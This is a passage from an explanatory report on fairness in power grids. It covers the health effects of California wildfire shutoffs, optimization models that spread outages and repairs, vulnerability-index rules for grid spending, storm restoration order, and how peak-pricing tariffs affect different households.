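Wilner and colleagues tested whether shutoffs send more people to the hospital. They used California records of emergency visits and unplanned admissions from 2013 to 2019, including 6.7 million for respiratory problems. For each patient, they compared the day of the visit with the same weekdays in the same month, so a Monday in October was compared with the other Mondays that October. Because each patient is compared with themselves, lasting differences between patients, such as income, smoking or chronic illness, cannot explain the result.

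The odds of a respiratory visit were 6 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 11 percent) on days when a shutoff left more than 593 customers in a patient's zip code without power. The effect was stronger for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition that many people treat with oxygen concentrators. On shutoff days with wildfire smoke at 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, the odds were 16 percent higher than on days with neither smoke nor a shutoff. The researchers found no increase in visits for heart or psychiatric problems.

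At the average rate of respiratory visits per zip code, a 6 percent increase means about one extra visit for every ten days of severe shutoff. That is modest, but it probably understates the harm to people who lost power, because the researchers counted everyone in a zip code as exposed, and a zip code can have thousands of customers. They also couldn't single out users of medical equipment, and they didn't measure deaths. The estimate could also be too high, because the researchers adjusted for temperature and smoke but not for wind or dust, which also differ on shutoff days and can irritate the lungs.

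None of this shows that shutoffs do more harm than good, because neither this study nor Burrows and colleagues' counted the fires that shutoffs prevented. The harm from a single fire like the Camp Fire would outweigh that of a great many emergency visits. But fires can still occur during a shutoff. *Beneath the smoke*, an article on the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, reports that millions of people in Southern California lost power that month, many of them because of shutoffs, and that the grid was still a leading suspected cause of two of the fires. People who lost power in smoky areas could not run an air filter.

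### Keeping a tally of past outages

Shutting off many different combinations of lines may reduce fire risk by about the same amount while cutting power to different communities. If so, an operator could spread the outages across communities with little added fire risk. Kody and colleagues tested this on a standard test grid with 73 buses, 99 generators and 120 lines, which they placed on a map of southern California, Arizona and Nevada. They simulated June 13 to 22, 2021, a period of sustained fire danger, using real demand patterns from California and federal forecasts of fire potential along each line's route.

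Each day, their program first finds the best plan without regard to fairness and records the remaining fire risk. It then searches for a fairer plan whose remaining risk is at most 5 percent higher. The researchers argue that 5 percent may be within the margin of error of the risk estimates.

To judge fairness, the program keeps a running tally for each bus of the energy it has already lost:

> tally = yesterday's loss + 0.9 × the previous day's loss + 0.9² × the loss the day before that, and so on

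The three-feeder example lacked this kind of memory. Suppose A, B and C have equal value, the program must cut 40 MWh each day, and it penalizes each new megawatt-hour cut from a feeder in proportion to that feeder's tally. If it cuts C on the first day, C's tally is 40 and the others' are zero, so it cuts one of the others on the second day, say B. On the third day the tallies are 0 for A, 40 for B and 36 for C, so it cuts A. On the fourth day they are 40, 36 and 32.4, so it cuts C again, and the penalty has produced a rotation without anyone writing a schedule.

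Kody and colleagues compared this weighted penalty with two other methods. One minimizes the largest tally of any bus, a form of the max-min rule. The other minimizes the range, the gap between the largest and smallest tallies. All three objectives also include the total load lost, and a number called β sets its weight relative to fairness. Three of the resulting plans show how much the choice matters.

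| Method | Demand lost over ten days | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Penalty weighted by past outages (β = 0.75) | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest range between buses (β = 0.25) | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The weighted penalty spread the outages much more evenly for one extra percentage point of lost demand. It also switched off different lines, so the operator would have gained less by choosing the lines first and sharing out the remaining power afterward. Minimizing the range made the losses almost uniform, but more than tripled the total. (The paper calls this a 30 percent increase, but it is 30 percentage points.)

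Kody and colleagues suspect that the solver cut power at some buses only to narrow the gap. If, for example, ten towns each need 100 MWh and one must go dark because its only line is too dangerous, the range between the largest and smallest losses is 100 MWh. No plan can lower the largest loss, but the solver can bring the range to zero by blacking out the other nine towns too. With β at 0.25, the improvement in the fairness score is worth more than three times the penalty for the extra lost power, so the solver blacks out every town. It stops doing so only when β is above about 0.53. This illustrates the levelling-down objection, because nine towns lose power and the town on the dangerous line gains nothing.

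The weighted penalty and the max-min method don't have this flaw, since a new outage never improves either score. But all three methods measure losses in megawatt-hours, without adjusting for the size of the place that loses power. A village that needs 20 MWh a day loses 60 MWh if it is dark for three days, which is less than the loss to a city that goes without 100 of the 2,000 MWh it needs. Minimizing the largest loss would then protect the city. Measuring the share of demand lost, or hours without power, would treat the village better.

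Fairness reduced efficiency only slightly on the test network, but it may reduce it more on real grids. The test network has so many generators and alternative routes that operators can switch off many lines and still serve most customers. When Kody and colleagues gave fairness more weight, the results also became erratic. They attributed this mostly to planning one day at a time and proposed looking several days ahead. That would make a slow calculation slower, and researchers have since tried using machine learning to choose which lines to switch off, partly to save time.

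### Directing money by a vulnerability index

A utility can avoid choosing between fire risk and shutoffs by burying its lines, but at $5 million to $10 million a mile, it can't bury them all. In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024) studied who would benefit from a limited budget under different rules for spending it. They used a synthetic grid with 6,717 buses, modeled on the Texas network, and assigned census data to each bus. Texas utilities have not traditionally used fire shutoffs, so the study's scenarios are hypothetical.

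One set of rules came from Justice40, a policy that President Biden created in 2021. Its goal was to direct 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal investments, including those in clean energy and climate, to disadvantaged communities. A federal screening tool identified those communities by census tract. In general, a tract qualified if it was above the 65th percentile nationally for low income and above the 90th for at least one burden, such as flood risk or pollution. Land within the boundaries of a federally recognized tribe also qualified.

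Pollack and colleagues interpreted the 40 percent as a share of the money spent and, alternatively, as a share of the outages avoided. They tested each reading with the federal tool and with the Social Vulnerability Index, while still minimizing the total load lost. Separately, they tested a max-min rule that minimized the largest percentage loss among five racial and ethnic groups. The table gives results from their 2025 revision for five days of high fire risk and a budget of $1 billion, enough to bury about 140 miles of line at their assumed cost of $7 million a mile.

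| Rule for spending $1 billion | Everyone | Low-income | Hispanic | White | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending, for comparison | 1.22% | 0.92% | 1.70% | 1.12% | 2.52% |
| Smallest total loss | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.48% | 0.29% | 0.97% |
| 40% of money to tracts on the federal list | 0.35% | 0.34% | 0.48% | 0.34% | 1.07% |
| 40% of avoided outages to tracts on the federal list | 0.45% | 0.40% | 0.58% | 0.47% | 1.41% |
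| 40% of money to tracts with high vulnerability scores | 0.37% | 0.34% | 0.51% | 0.35% | 1.18% |
| 40% of avoided outages to tracts with high vulnerability scores | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.49% | 0.37% | 0.88% |
| Max-min rule across groups | 0.49% | 0.45% | 0.67% | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| Max-min rule plus 40% of avoided outages to the federal list | 0.41% | 0.38% | 0.54% | 0.40% | 0.79% |

Each figure is the percentage of a group's electricity demand that goes unserved. Without any investment, low-income Texans lost a smaller share than average, which fits the weak link between income and outages in the 2021 blackouts. Indigenous Texans lost about twice the average. Three of the four versions of the 40 percent rule left Indigenous Texans worse off than minimizing total unserved demand did, and none helped low-income residents.

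A share rule can fail in this way because a plan can satisfy it by helping other people less. Suppose the best plan avoids 100 MWh of outages, 35 of them in listed tracts. Its 35 percent share breaks the rule. A plan that avoids 80 MWh, 33 of them in listed tracts, passes with 41 percent, although the listed tracts also do worse than under the best plan. A guaranteed minimum benefit for those tracts would not have this loophole.

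The indices also identified the wrong places, since the tracts they flagged were less likely than average to lose power in the simulation. About 40 percent of all Texas tracts were on the federal list, but only 37 percent of the tracts that lost power were. For the Social Vulnerability Index, the figures were 38 and 28 percent. Pollack and colleagues attribute this to what they call the curse of aggregation. Indigenous people make up less than 1 percent of Texans and less than 5 percent of residents even in the tracts where their share is highest. Their poverty rate is nearly double that of white Texans, but they are too few to change a tract's average much, so the tract does not qualify.

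The researchers built a more specific index from Texas income rankings and wildfire risk alone, but it still missed many of the high-risk tracts in the north and west of the state. An average for a whole tract hides small groups regardless of which variables it includes.

The max-min rule avoids this by working with groups instead of places, and it reduced the Indigenous figure from 0.97 to 0.75 percent. But it raised the overall figure by about half, from 0.33 to 0.49 percent. The figure for Hispanic Texans, who make up about 40 percent of the population and already lost more than average, rose from 0.48 to 0.67 percent. Even someone who gives priority to the worst-off might think these added losses too large to justify a gain for less than 1 percent of the population. Combining the max-min rule with a 40 percent rule achieved most of the gain with half the added loss.

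As with the three feeders, the max-min rule doesn't determine how anyone but the worst-off fares, so the revised study adds a second step that keeps the chosen lines and minimizes the total loss. The results in the two versions of the paper suggest how much this step matters. Black residents lost 0.70 percent of their power in the 2024 combined plan and 0.07 percent in the corresponding 2025 plan, while Indigenous residents lost 0.79 percent in both.

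The group results are less precise than they look because the model does not identify which households at a bus lose power. It divides each outage among groups according to their share of the local population. Since Indigenous Texans are a small minority everywhere, protecting them in this model means protecting particular rural areas where most residents belong to other groups. Pollack and colleagues note that explicit racial protections are illegal in some states, including California under Proposition 209, and that their legality is uncertain elsewhere. A planner might avoid this legal problem by selecting the same areas based on their expected hours without power rather than race.

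President Trump ended Justice40 in January 2025, so its 40 percent goal no longer guides federal spending. States and utilities can still use an index to decide where money goes, and the same weaknesses would apply.

### Weighting fire damage or weighting outages

In simulations of a 24-bus grid placed near Los Angeles, Greenough and colleagues use the Social Vulnerability Index to choose which power lines to switch off. They define a line's risk as the chance that it starts a fire multiplied by the expected damage, such as acres burned. They weight the damage by the average vulnerability score of the census tracts the line crosses. The solver minimizes cost while keeping the total weighted risk under a limit.

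Suppose two lines are equally likely to start a fire that would burn 1,000 acres. One crosses tracts with a score of 0.8, the other tracts with a score of 0.2. With the weights, the first line counts as four times as risky, so the solver will tend to switch it off first. If that line also supplies the people who live along it, the more vulnerable community is safer from fire but more likely to lose power. The model applies no corresponding weight to outages and values lost electricity at $5,000 per MWh for all customers. Greenough and colleagues report total costs and total weighted risk, which do not show who would lose power.

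Mao and colleagues' model of disaster recovery multiplies lost power by the same index, so the solver keeps vulnerable places supplied. Weighting either fire risk or lost power this way can be reasonable, because people without a car or much money have more trouble both escaping a fire and coping with three days without electricity. If a planner applied the index to both harms, and the same people lived beside the line and depended on it, the two weights would cancel out. Whether to switch off that line would again depend on how the planner compares a small chance of a fire with a nearly certain outage. For a household with an oxygen concentrator, $5,000 per MWh is a poor measure of the harm from that outage.

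## The order of repairs after storms

After a storm, a utility cannot repair everything at once, so it has to decide who gets power back first. Utilities generally follow a written order of priorities. Researchers have tested fairer alternatives on simulated networks, using conventional optimizers.

### Why the largest repairs come first

The Department of Energy's *Restoring Power After a Storm* (2018) describes six steps. Crews restore power plants, then high-voltage lines, then substations. Essential services such as hospitals, nursing homes and water systems come next. Crews then make the repairs that reconnect the most customers in the least time and leave individual homes and small groups until last.

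The way power flows through the grid determines much of the repair order, since fixing the wire on a street restores no power while its substation is out. The repairs that must come first also tend to reconnect the most people. According to MidAmerican Energy's *Restoration Priorities*, a substation usually serves several thousand people, a feeder several hundred to more than 1,000 customers, and a tap line, which branches off a feeder into a neighborhood, between 20 and a few hundred. The hard choices come further down the network, when crews could make either of two repairs and one would reconnect far more people.

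The main reliability statistic favors the larger one. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes that the average customer spends without power in a year:

> SAIDI = total minutes that customers spend without power / number of customers

Suppose a storm cuts off a town, a suburb and a remote valley, and the utility has two crews. Each repair needs one crew, and a second crew would not speed it up.

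| Place | Homes | Repair time, including travel | Homes reconnected per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1,200 | 4 hours | 300 |
| Suburb | 600 | 4 hours | 150 |
| Valley | 60 | 6 hours | 10 |

To reconnect homes as fast as possible, the crews start with the town and the suburb, where power returns after four hours. One crew then drives to the valley, where the outage lasts ten hours. The total across all homes is 7,800 hours without power. If one crew goes to the valley first, power returns there after six hours but reaches the suburb only after eight, and the total rises to 9,960. This shortens the longest wait by two hours, but 600 homes wait four hours longer so that 60 can wait four hours less. Many people would accept the usual order in this case.

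The rule is harder to defend when the storm keeps causing damage. If two more faults appear in the first four hours, each affecting 300 homes and taking four hours to fix, both rank above the valley, which now waits 14 hours. Because the rule doesn't count time already spent waiting, new faults can keep pushing the valley back. For a utility with 100,000 customers, leaving the valley dark for another day would add less than a minute to SAIDI, which counts a home with a ventilator the same as any other.

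Outage records show a similar pattern. *Heterogeneous recovery from large scale power failures* (2020) found that crews often quickly repaired failures affecting more than 100 customers, while repairs to smaller failures were often delayed.

Many reliability figures also leave out the worst storms. Under the standard method, a "major event day" is one whose SAIDI exceeds a threshold based on the previous five years, and utilities report results with and without such days. *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*, from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, shows that the average South Carolina customer spent 167 minutes without power in 2023 and 3,137 minutes, more than two days, in 2024. Without major events, the figure fell from 126 minutes to 118.

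*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) proposes a companion index that counts only large events, which utilities could calculate from data they already collect. But an average can still hide a group of customers with poor service. To find such groups, Concentric Energy Advisors' *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026) recommends two existing measures, which count customers with repeated interruptions and customers with very long ones. With a nine-hour limit, the second measure would count all 60 valley homes under the usual repair order and none if a crew went there first.

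### Eight hurricanes in the Southeast

A rule that ignores income could still make poor people wait longer if remote or neglected places tend to be poor. In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023) looked for this effect in eight hurricanes between 2017 and 2020, including Irma, Michael and Laura. The storms cut power to more than 15 million customers in 588 counties across nine southeastern states.

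For each county and storm, the researchers measured the time from the peak of the outage until fewer than 5 percent of customers were without power. They excluded counties where outages never reached 5 percent of customers. The main analysis also excluded outages of less than an hour, which left 862 observations. They measured poverty with the socioeconomic part of the Social Vulnerability Index, which covers income, housing costs, education and health insurance.

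Before any adjustment for other factors, outages that peaked at about 3,000 customers lasted around 6 hours in less vulnerable counties and 21 hours in more vulnerable ones. The more vulnerable counties might also have had stronger winds or more scattered homes, so the researchers ran a regression that accounted for the peak number of customers without power, wind speed, flood risk, population, land area, type of utility, and differences between storms and between states. It also included conditions in neighboring counties, where outages tend to last about as long.

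After these adjustments, a county ten percentile points higher on socioeconomic vulnerability had an outage 6.1 percent longer, or about 170 minutes on average. At that rate, an outage in a county at the 90th percentile would last about 50 percent longer than in one at the 20th. Three other types of regression gave estimates of 112 to 144 minutes. The parts of the index that cover household makeup, race and ethnicity, and housing and transport had no significant link with outage length in the main analysis. But among counties with at least tropical-storm winds, those with higher minority scores got power back sooner.

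The income result is less certain for any single storm. The estimate was positive for seven of the eight, but statistically significant at the 5 percent level only for Michael and Sally. It was negative for Isaias. Pooling the storms is reasonable because each one alone gives a very imprecise estimate, but the 170-minute figure should not serve as a forecast for the next hurricane.

The measure also leaves out the people who wait longest. In a county with 10,000 customers, it stops counting time when 499 still have no power, and those are likely to include the individual homes that crews leave until last.

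### Repair order or older equipment

Ganz and colleagues suspect that the standard repair order prolongs outages in vulnerable communities, because these communities tend to be farther from commercial and industrial centers. Their finding that densely populated counties recovered sooner fits this explanation. But in Route Fifty's *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer*, Ji and Ganz also suggest that poorer neighborhoods may have older equipment that needs more extensive repairs. County totals cannot separate these explanations, but dispatch records could, because they would show whether crews arrived later in poor areas or arrived at the same time and took longer to finish.

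Old equipment could also cause more homes to lose power to begin with. The 6.1 percent figure excludes that part of the burden because it comes from comparing counties with the same peak number of customers without power.

Other research has reached different findings on how much the repairs matter. *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice* (An and Kim, 2025) used daily outage data by zip code in California, Texas and Georgia over 18 months. Densely populated areas generally had shorter interruptions, but Black, Hispanic and low-income areas had more severe outages than white and high-income areas of similar density. The study found little evidence that hazard exposure or past underinvestment explained the gap, and its checks suggested that restoration was slower in minority areas.

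*Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the clearest differences arose before repairs began. The study used satellite images of nighttime light from 30 hurricanes in 18 states between 2012 and 2024. Each ten-point rise in a census tract's minority score was associated with a 3.5 percentage point higher chance of a detectable outage. Accounting for tree cover and paved surfaces reduced this to 0.7 points, though differences in the built environment may be part of how segregation leads to weaker grids.

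Recovery differed much less. After 30 days, affected tracts had regained 77 percent of their lost light on average, and each ten-point rise in socioeconomic vulnerability lowered that by only 0.3 percentage points. A measurement taken after a month would miss a delay of a few hours, so this finding is consistent with the 170 minutes. It still suggests that changing the repair order would leave much of the inequality in place. Sturdier lines and better tree trimming would be needed to reduce the number of homes that lose power.

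### A simulated recovery with ten workers

Mao and colleagues compared repair plans by simulating the 24 hours after a disaster. Six broken lines split their 33-bus network into seven areas. Area 1 is still connected to the main grid, and Areas 4 and 7 can supply themselves from local generation. Area 2 has a generator, solar panels and batteries, but they cannot meet all its demand. Areas 3, 5 and 6 have no power. Ten workers are available, and each line takes between 20 and 50 worker-hours to fix.

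The benchmark plan minimizes total cost, with lost power valued at $2,000 per MWh in every area and delivered power costing $73. Workers reconnect Areas 5 and 3 first, then Area 2, where demand is high. Area 6 uses less power and has no generation of its own, so it has no electricity for 17 hours.

The max-min plan, the strictest form of horizontal fairness, reconnects Area 6 right after Areas 5 and 3. This shortens Area 6's blackout from 17 hours to 10, but it also means deeper power cuts in parts of Area 2 between 5 and 11 p.m., when the area's solar output has faded.

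The researchers also tested weaker forms of horizontal fairness and plans with vertical fairness, which give more protection to buses with high vulnerability scores. The last column below shows the average share of demand served over the 24 hours at the worst-served bus.

| Plan | Total cost | Reduction in energy delivered | Worst-served bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | $14,700 | 0% | 29% |
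| Horizontal, α = 1, cost increase limited to 25% | $16,000 | 1.0% | 42% |
| Horizontal, α = 1 | $22,700 | 6.0% | 38% |
| Horizontal, α = 2 | $27,600 | 9.7% | 58% |
| Horizontal, α = 5 | $25,700 | 8.3% | 58% |
| Horizontal, max-min | $22,400 | 5.8% | 58% |
| Vertical, no protected minimum | $25,900 | 8.4% | 37% |
| Vertical, every bus keeps 75% of its service under α = 2 | $26,000 | 8.4% | 58% |

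The max-min plan costs 52 percent more than the benchmark but delivers only 6 percent less energy. The figures differ so much because the benchmark already serves most of the demand. Undelivered energy rises from about 5 MWh to 9 MWh, out of roughly 74 MWh demanded.

The plan with a cost limit may be the most useful for a real utility. It costs 8.6 percent more than the benchmark and delivers 1 percent less energy, but the worst-served bus loses the equivalent of 14 hours of power instead of 17. Raising the limit to 40 or 50 percent brought no further improvement. Because a line is either repaired or broken, the possible plans differ in steps, not gradually, and the max-min plan slightly exceeds the 50 percent limit.

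### Reconnecting an area and sharing its power

Some of the unfairness in the simulation comes from the repair order. If Area 6 is dark for 17 of the 24 hours, it can receive at most 7/24, or 29 percent, of its power, whatever priority the operator gives it afterward. Reconnecting it after ten hours raises that maximum to 58 percent. Local generation could raise it too, as Areas 4 and 7 show.

Once an area is connected, an operator can change who gets the available power without moving repair crews. Areas 2 and 6 share a limited supply in the evening. Under the vertical plans, a bus with the highest vulnerability score keeps all its power during those hours, while two neighboring buses with the lowest score take more of the cuts. The plans that protect 75 and 85 percent of each bus's earlier service use the same repair schedule and differ only in how they share the power. Dividing power this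 way requires equipment that can control supply to small groups of customers. A utility that can only switch whole feeders can do this only to a limited extent.

An operator therefore needs to know why a place is badly served before choosing a remedy. For example, a vulnerability weight in the power-sharing software does not help a valley that repair crews have not reached.

The vertical results demonstrate the method but don't describe real communities, because Mao and colleagues gave the buses random scores from 1 to 5. They also show why horizontal and vertical fairness can agree in one network and conflict in another. Suppose two villages need 10 MWh each, only 10 MWh is available, and the first village is twice as vulnerable as the second. If a late repair limits the first village to 4 MWh, giving it 4 and the second village 6 is the best possible result by both standards. If crews reconnect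 it sooner, horizontal fairness calls for 5 MWh each, while vertical fairness calls for 6.7 for the first village and 3.3 for the second. The standards agree in the first case because the broken line rules out the allocations on which they differ.

### Why the strictest rule was not the most expensive

The max-min plan cost less than every intermediate horizontal plan that had no cost limit. One reason is that the fairness formula uses shares of demand, while the cost depends on megawatt-hours.

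The repair times help explain the result. With α at 1 or below, the workers start with lines that help Areas 2, 3 and 6. Area 5, the third-largest user of power, then waits about 15 hours, which is expensive. The max-min rule requires only that the worst-served bus do as well as possible. Reconnecting all three areas without power takes at least 95 worker-hours, so with ten workers and a schedule in whole hours, the last area must wait ten hours. Several repair orders meet that deadline, and the solver picks the cheapest, which reconnects Area 5 early.

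When the researchers gave every bus the same demand, the anomaly disappeared, and the energy lost to fairness rose with α before leveling off at 14 percent. A utility therefore cannot assume that the strictest rule will lose little energy, but it should test several rules on its own network before settling for a compromise.

### When the damage is not yet known

Mao and colleagues assume that the operator knows about all the damage at the start, and their model leaves out travel time. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) addresses storms in which new faults keep appearing. Its method uses past failures to estimate where faults are likely, then divides the territory so that each crew can expect the same number of faults. Assigning each fault to the nearest crew could leave one crew with eight faults and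 its neighbors with none. The method instead gives each crew's region a weight and adjusts the weights to move the boundaries until the expected workloads match. Each crew then replans its route as new faults come in. The researchers tested the method in simulations of a 69-bus network.

Dividing the work by faults instead of customers should help the valley in the earlier example, because a crew would already be responsible for it when the storm hit. But rural customers could still wait longer even if every crew had the same number of faults, because crews spend more time driving where faults are far apart.

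## Peak pricing and automated demand response

When customers use less electricity in the early evening, a utility has less to generate or ration. Time-of-use tariffs encourage this by charging more at set hours of the day. Critical peak pricing raises the price steeply on a few days that the utility announces in advance. Rebate programs keep the price the same and pay customers for using less. These are all forms of demand response, and in some programs the utility's software turns down equipment in people's homes.

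Demand response can lower costs for everybody, because the plants and lines that serve the busiest hours sit idle for much of the year. Nobody loses power, but households can face higher bills, hotter or colder homes, or evenings rearranged around the price of electricity. The tariffs described here are fixed schedules, and the automated trial used commands set in advance, so no learned model chose whose power to reduce.

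### Two households that use the same amount

*Distributional effects of Time of Use tariffs based on electricity demand* (Yunusov and Torriti, 2021) applied several tariffs from earlier studies to British meter data. One tariff charges 22.9 pence per kilowatt-hour (kWh) from 4 to 8 p.m. and 10.6 pence at all other times, compared with a flat price of 13.6 pence.

Suppose two households each use 10 kWh a day, including 3 kWh between 4 and 8 p.m. One can move a third of that peak use by running the washing machine and dishwasher later, but the other cannot because its peak use is for cooking, lighting and keeping a sick person comfortable.

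| Household | Peak use per day | Off-peak use per day | Yearly bill at the flat price | Yearly bill on the time-of-use tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can move a third of its peak use | 2 kWh | 8 kWh | £496 | £477 |
| Cannot move any | 3 kWh | 7 kWh | £496 | £522 |

If the two prices match the cost of supplying power at those hours, moving that one kilowatt-hour a day saves the system about £45 a year. The tariff lowers the total cost but raises the second household's bill by £25.

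A good argument for the tariff is that customers who use little at peak were subsidizing these households under the flat price. At those costs, each household's original pattern of use cost £522 a year to supply, but each paid only £496. On this tariff, a household pays less than at the flat price if less than about 24 percent of its use falls at peak. One that has always used only 2 kWh at peak gets the £477 bill without changing anything. Whether a household gains therefore depends on its existing pattern as well as its ability to change, and poor households can do well on one and badly on the other.

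Engelman Lado, Chen and Amin (2025), in *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?*, separate these effects in a mathematical model. In the simplest case, where a household's use falls in a straight line as the price rises, its change in welfare is

> A × the sum, over peak and off-peak hours, of [ −(use at the flat price) × (price change) + ½ × b × (price change)² ]

The first term in the brackets is the change in the bill if the household keeps its use the same. The second is the value of its flexibility, where b is how much its use responds to the price. Because the price change is squared, flexibility is worth most where prices change most. In the example, the peak price rises by 9.3 pence and the off-peak price falls by 3, so the same flexibility is worth almost ten times as much at peak. A household that can easily run a heater at midday but has to cook at six therefore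 gains little from its flexibility.

A stands for how much an extra pound matters to the household. It is larger for poor households, which makes their gains and losses bigger but doesn't change whether they gain or lose. In the model, the more customers can cut back at peak, the less the peak price rises, which also helps those who can't cut back.

### Having to be flexible and choosing to be

*Time of Use Tariffs and Flexibility Capital* (Fell, 2023) uses the term "flexibility capital" for a household's capacity to change when it uses electricity. This capacity depends on technical factors, such as storage, automation and large electrical loads that can wait, and on social ones, such as work schedules and who lives in the home. Many of these factors are hard for people to change, and flexibility capital is unevenly distributed across households.

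Affluent households that can easily shift their electricity use away from peak hours can choose whether to do so, and they save money with little discomfort. Affluent households that can't shift their use pay more but hardly notice. Poorer households that can shift their use may have no real choice about it, and they may have to give up some comfort to save money. Poorer households that can't shift their use face higher bills that strain their budgets.

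Judging a tariff by how much people cut their peak electricity use is risky, because a meter can't distinguish a family sitting in the heat from one whose smart thermostat cooled a well-insulated house before the peak. Engelman Lado and colleagues cite research in Arizona in which low-income households waited until their homes were 4.7 to 7.5°F hotter than those of richer households before they turned on the air conditioning.

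### A randomized pilot in the southwestern United States

White and Sintov's *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups* provides the best evidence on vulnerable groups. They analyzed 7,487 households in a summer pilot that a utility ran in a hot part of the southwestern United States. The households had volunteered, and the utility randomly assigned them to stay on a flat rate or move to one of two time-of-use rates with different peak hours and prices. They compared households' bills and whether people reported seeking medical attention for heat-related conditions.

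Bills rose for participants on both time-of-use rates. The table shows how four groups fared relative to households that were not vulnerable.

| Group | Rise in bill | Health and comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly residents | Larger | No clear result for medical care |
| Residents with disabilities | Larger | Sought heat-related care more often |
| Low-income households | Smaller | Reported more discomfort from the heat |
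| Hispanic households | Smaller | Sought heat-related care more often |

Accounts of the study differ, mostly because they group people differently. The abstract gives the bill results for elderly and disabled occupants, and reports worse health for households with disabled and "ethnic minority" occupants. Ohio State University's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users* specifies that the minority health finding concerns Hispanic households. White and Sintov had a separate category for African American residents, so the finding should not be extended to them. Scientific American's *Switching to Renewables Can Hurt Vulnerable Groups* is the source for the discomfort reported among low-income residents.

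The evidence on elderly people's health is the least certain. In a short policy brief, *Varied health and financial impacts of time-of-use energy rates across sociodemographic groups*, White and Sintov wrote that elderly people and those with disabilities face higher bills and worse health under "some" time-of-use rates. Neither the main paper's abstract nor the university's release lists elderly households among those with worse health. The evidence that these tariffs raised elderly people's bills is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they made them ill. Households with young children, another vulnerable group, did better than average on health.

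The disabled and elderly groups were less likely than others to reduce their peak use or turn down the air conditioning, which explains their higher bills. White and Sintov suggest medical equipment as one reason, and older people are also comfortable over a narrower range of temperatures.

The result for Hispanic households is more troubling than their bills suggest. An evaluation based only on money would have found the tariff relatively mild for them, but a household can keep its bill down by going without cooling, and more frequent medical visits are what one would expect if some did. *Thinking about electricity systems for the future*, the researchers' own account, raises the possibility that attempts to control bills harmed health. The data don't prove this because they don't link individual illnesses to thermostat settings.

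Random assignment makes it credible that the tariffs caused the changes. It does less to explain why groups differed, because age, income and disability were not randomly assigned, and the groups may also have lived in different kinds of houses. The public accounts also give the direction of the differences but not their size. Sintov cautions that this was a single pilot in one place and one season. A tariff that raises summer bills might lower winter ones, and the results probably depended heavily on the design of these two rates, which charged more during summer evenings.

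### Where poorer households gain

Maryland's results were much more favorable. From June 2019 to May 2021, three utilities there tested time-of-use rates on about 3,800 customers. The Brattle Group's *PC44 Time of Use Pilots Year One Evaluation*, prepared for the utilities, found that participants cut their summer peak demand by 10 to 14 percent and saved up to 10 percent on their bills. Low- and moderate-income customers responded much as others did. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *PC44 Pilot Expansion Order No. 90298* reports that these customers shifted a significant amount of their use in both summer and winter.

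This is evidence that poor households can respond to peak prices. It is consistent with the southwestern pilot, where low-income households had smaller bill increases than others. Elderly and disabled people had the largest increases in that pilot, which an average across all low-income households can hide.

Simulations also disagree about how low-income customers fare, and Engelman Lado and colleagues summarize three of them. Horowitz and Lave (2014) found that low-income customers often did worse under real-time pricing because their loads were smaller and less flexible. Simshauser and Downer (2016) found that lower-income households with flat patterns of use could gain. Burger and colleagues (2020) found that low-income customers might pay more, but that those able to respond could still gain overall once cheaper off-peak power was counted. Engelman Lado and colleagues attribute much of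 the disagreement to the usual assumption in such simulations that every household responds to prices equally, at every hour.

In Britain, whether high-income households gain or lose from peak pricing depends on where they live. Yunusov and Torriti used records from two projects, one with 13,000 electricity customers in North East England and one with 5,567 households in London, and assumed that nobody changed their behavior. In the North East, low-income households gained from every tariff but one, which raised their bills very slightly, while high-income households generally lost. In London, high-income households gained. Homes there reach their peak 60 to 90 minutes later, and well-off Londoners are less likely to be at home using electricity between 4 and 8 p.m. A tariff with fixed peak hours can therefore lower their bills because they work late.

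Gains and losses also varied by household type. In the North East, homes with a child under five or someone over 65 gained from all but one of the tariffs. When the researchers built artificial demand patterns from a national survey of how people spend their time, low-income single parents gained most, and high-income households lost whether or not they had children.

Elderly people gain in one study and lose in the other, but the studies differ in both climate and method. In the southwestern United States, air conditioning drives summer electricity use. The British figures are based on groups' average usage patterns and on commercial marketing profiles of postcodes, which are only a rough guide to income. They show which groups start with a favorable pattern, but they don't measure how peak pricing affects an ill person whose pattern is unfavorable.

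Torriti and Yunusov (2020), in *It’s only a matter of time*, looked for a social trait that would predict which households lose under peak pricing. They sorted households into 20 clusters by what people did between 4 and 8 p.m., then checked income, work status and family structure, and found that no single trait dominated. Activities were more informative. Single parents, for instance, were four times as likely to cook during the evening peak as during the rest of the day, and meals are hard to move. Retired couples did much of their laundry on weekday mornings. Discounts based on income alone would miss many households that lose under peak pricing, and some of the money would go to households that already benefit.

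### What automation changes

Responding to prices takes attention, and the reward for each response is small. If households don't respond because they lack time, software could respond for them. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a large Canadian utility in a trial of about 1,000 households from February 2022 to June 2023.

The researchers randomly offered eligible households a place in one of several groups. All the groups that took part in peak events had three or four a month. Each event lasted three hours, and households got notice 21 hours and again 2 hours ahead. A household earned 1 Canadian dollar for cutting its use by 10 percent, 2 dollars for 30 percent and 3 dollars for 50 percent, with larger rewards for the deeper cuts at some evening events. Every household had its own random event schedule, so the researchers could compare its use during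 events with its use at other times and with the use of households that had no event at that moment.

| Program | Who made the cut | Households | Average cut during events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The household, by hand | 242 | 5.3% |
| Tech | The household, through an app that controlled its devices | 184 | 4.8% |
| Central | The utility, unless the household overrode it | 177 | 26.3% |

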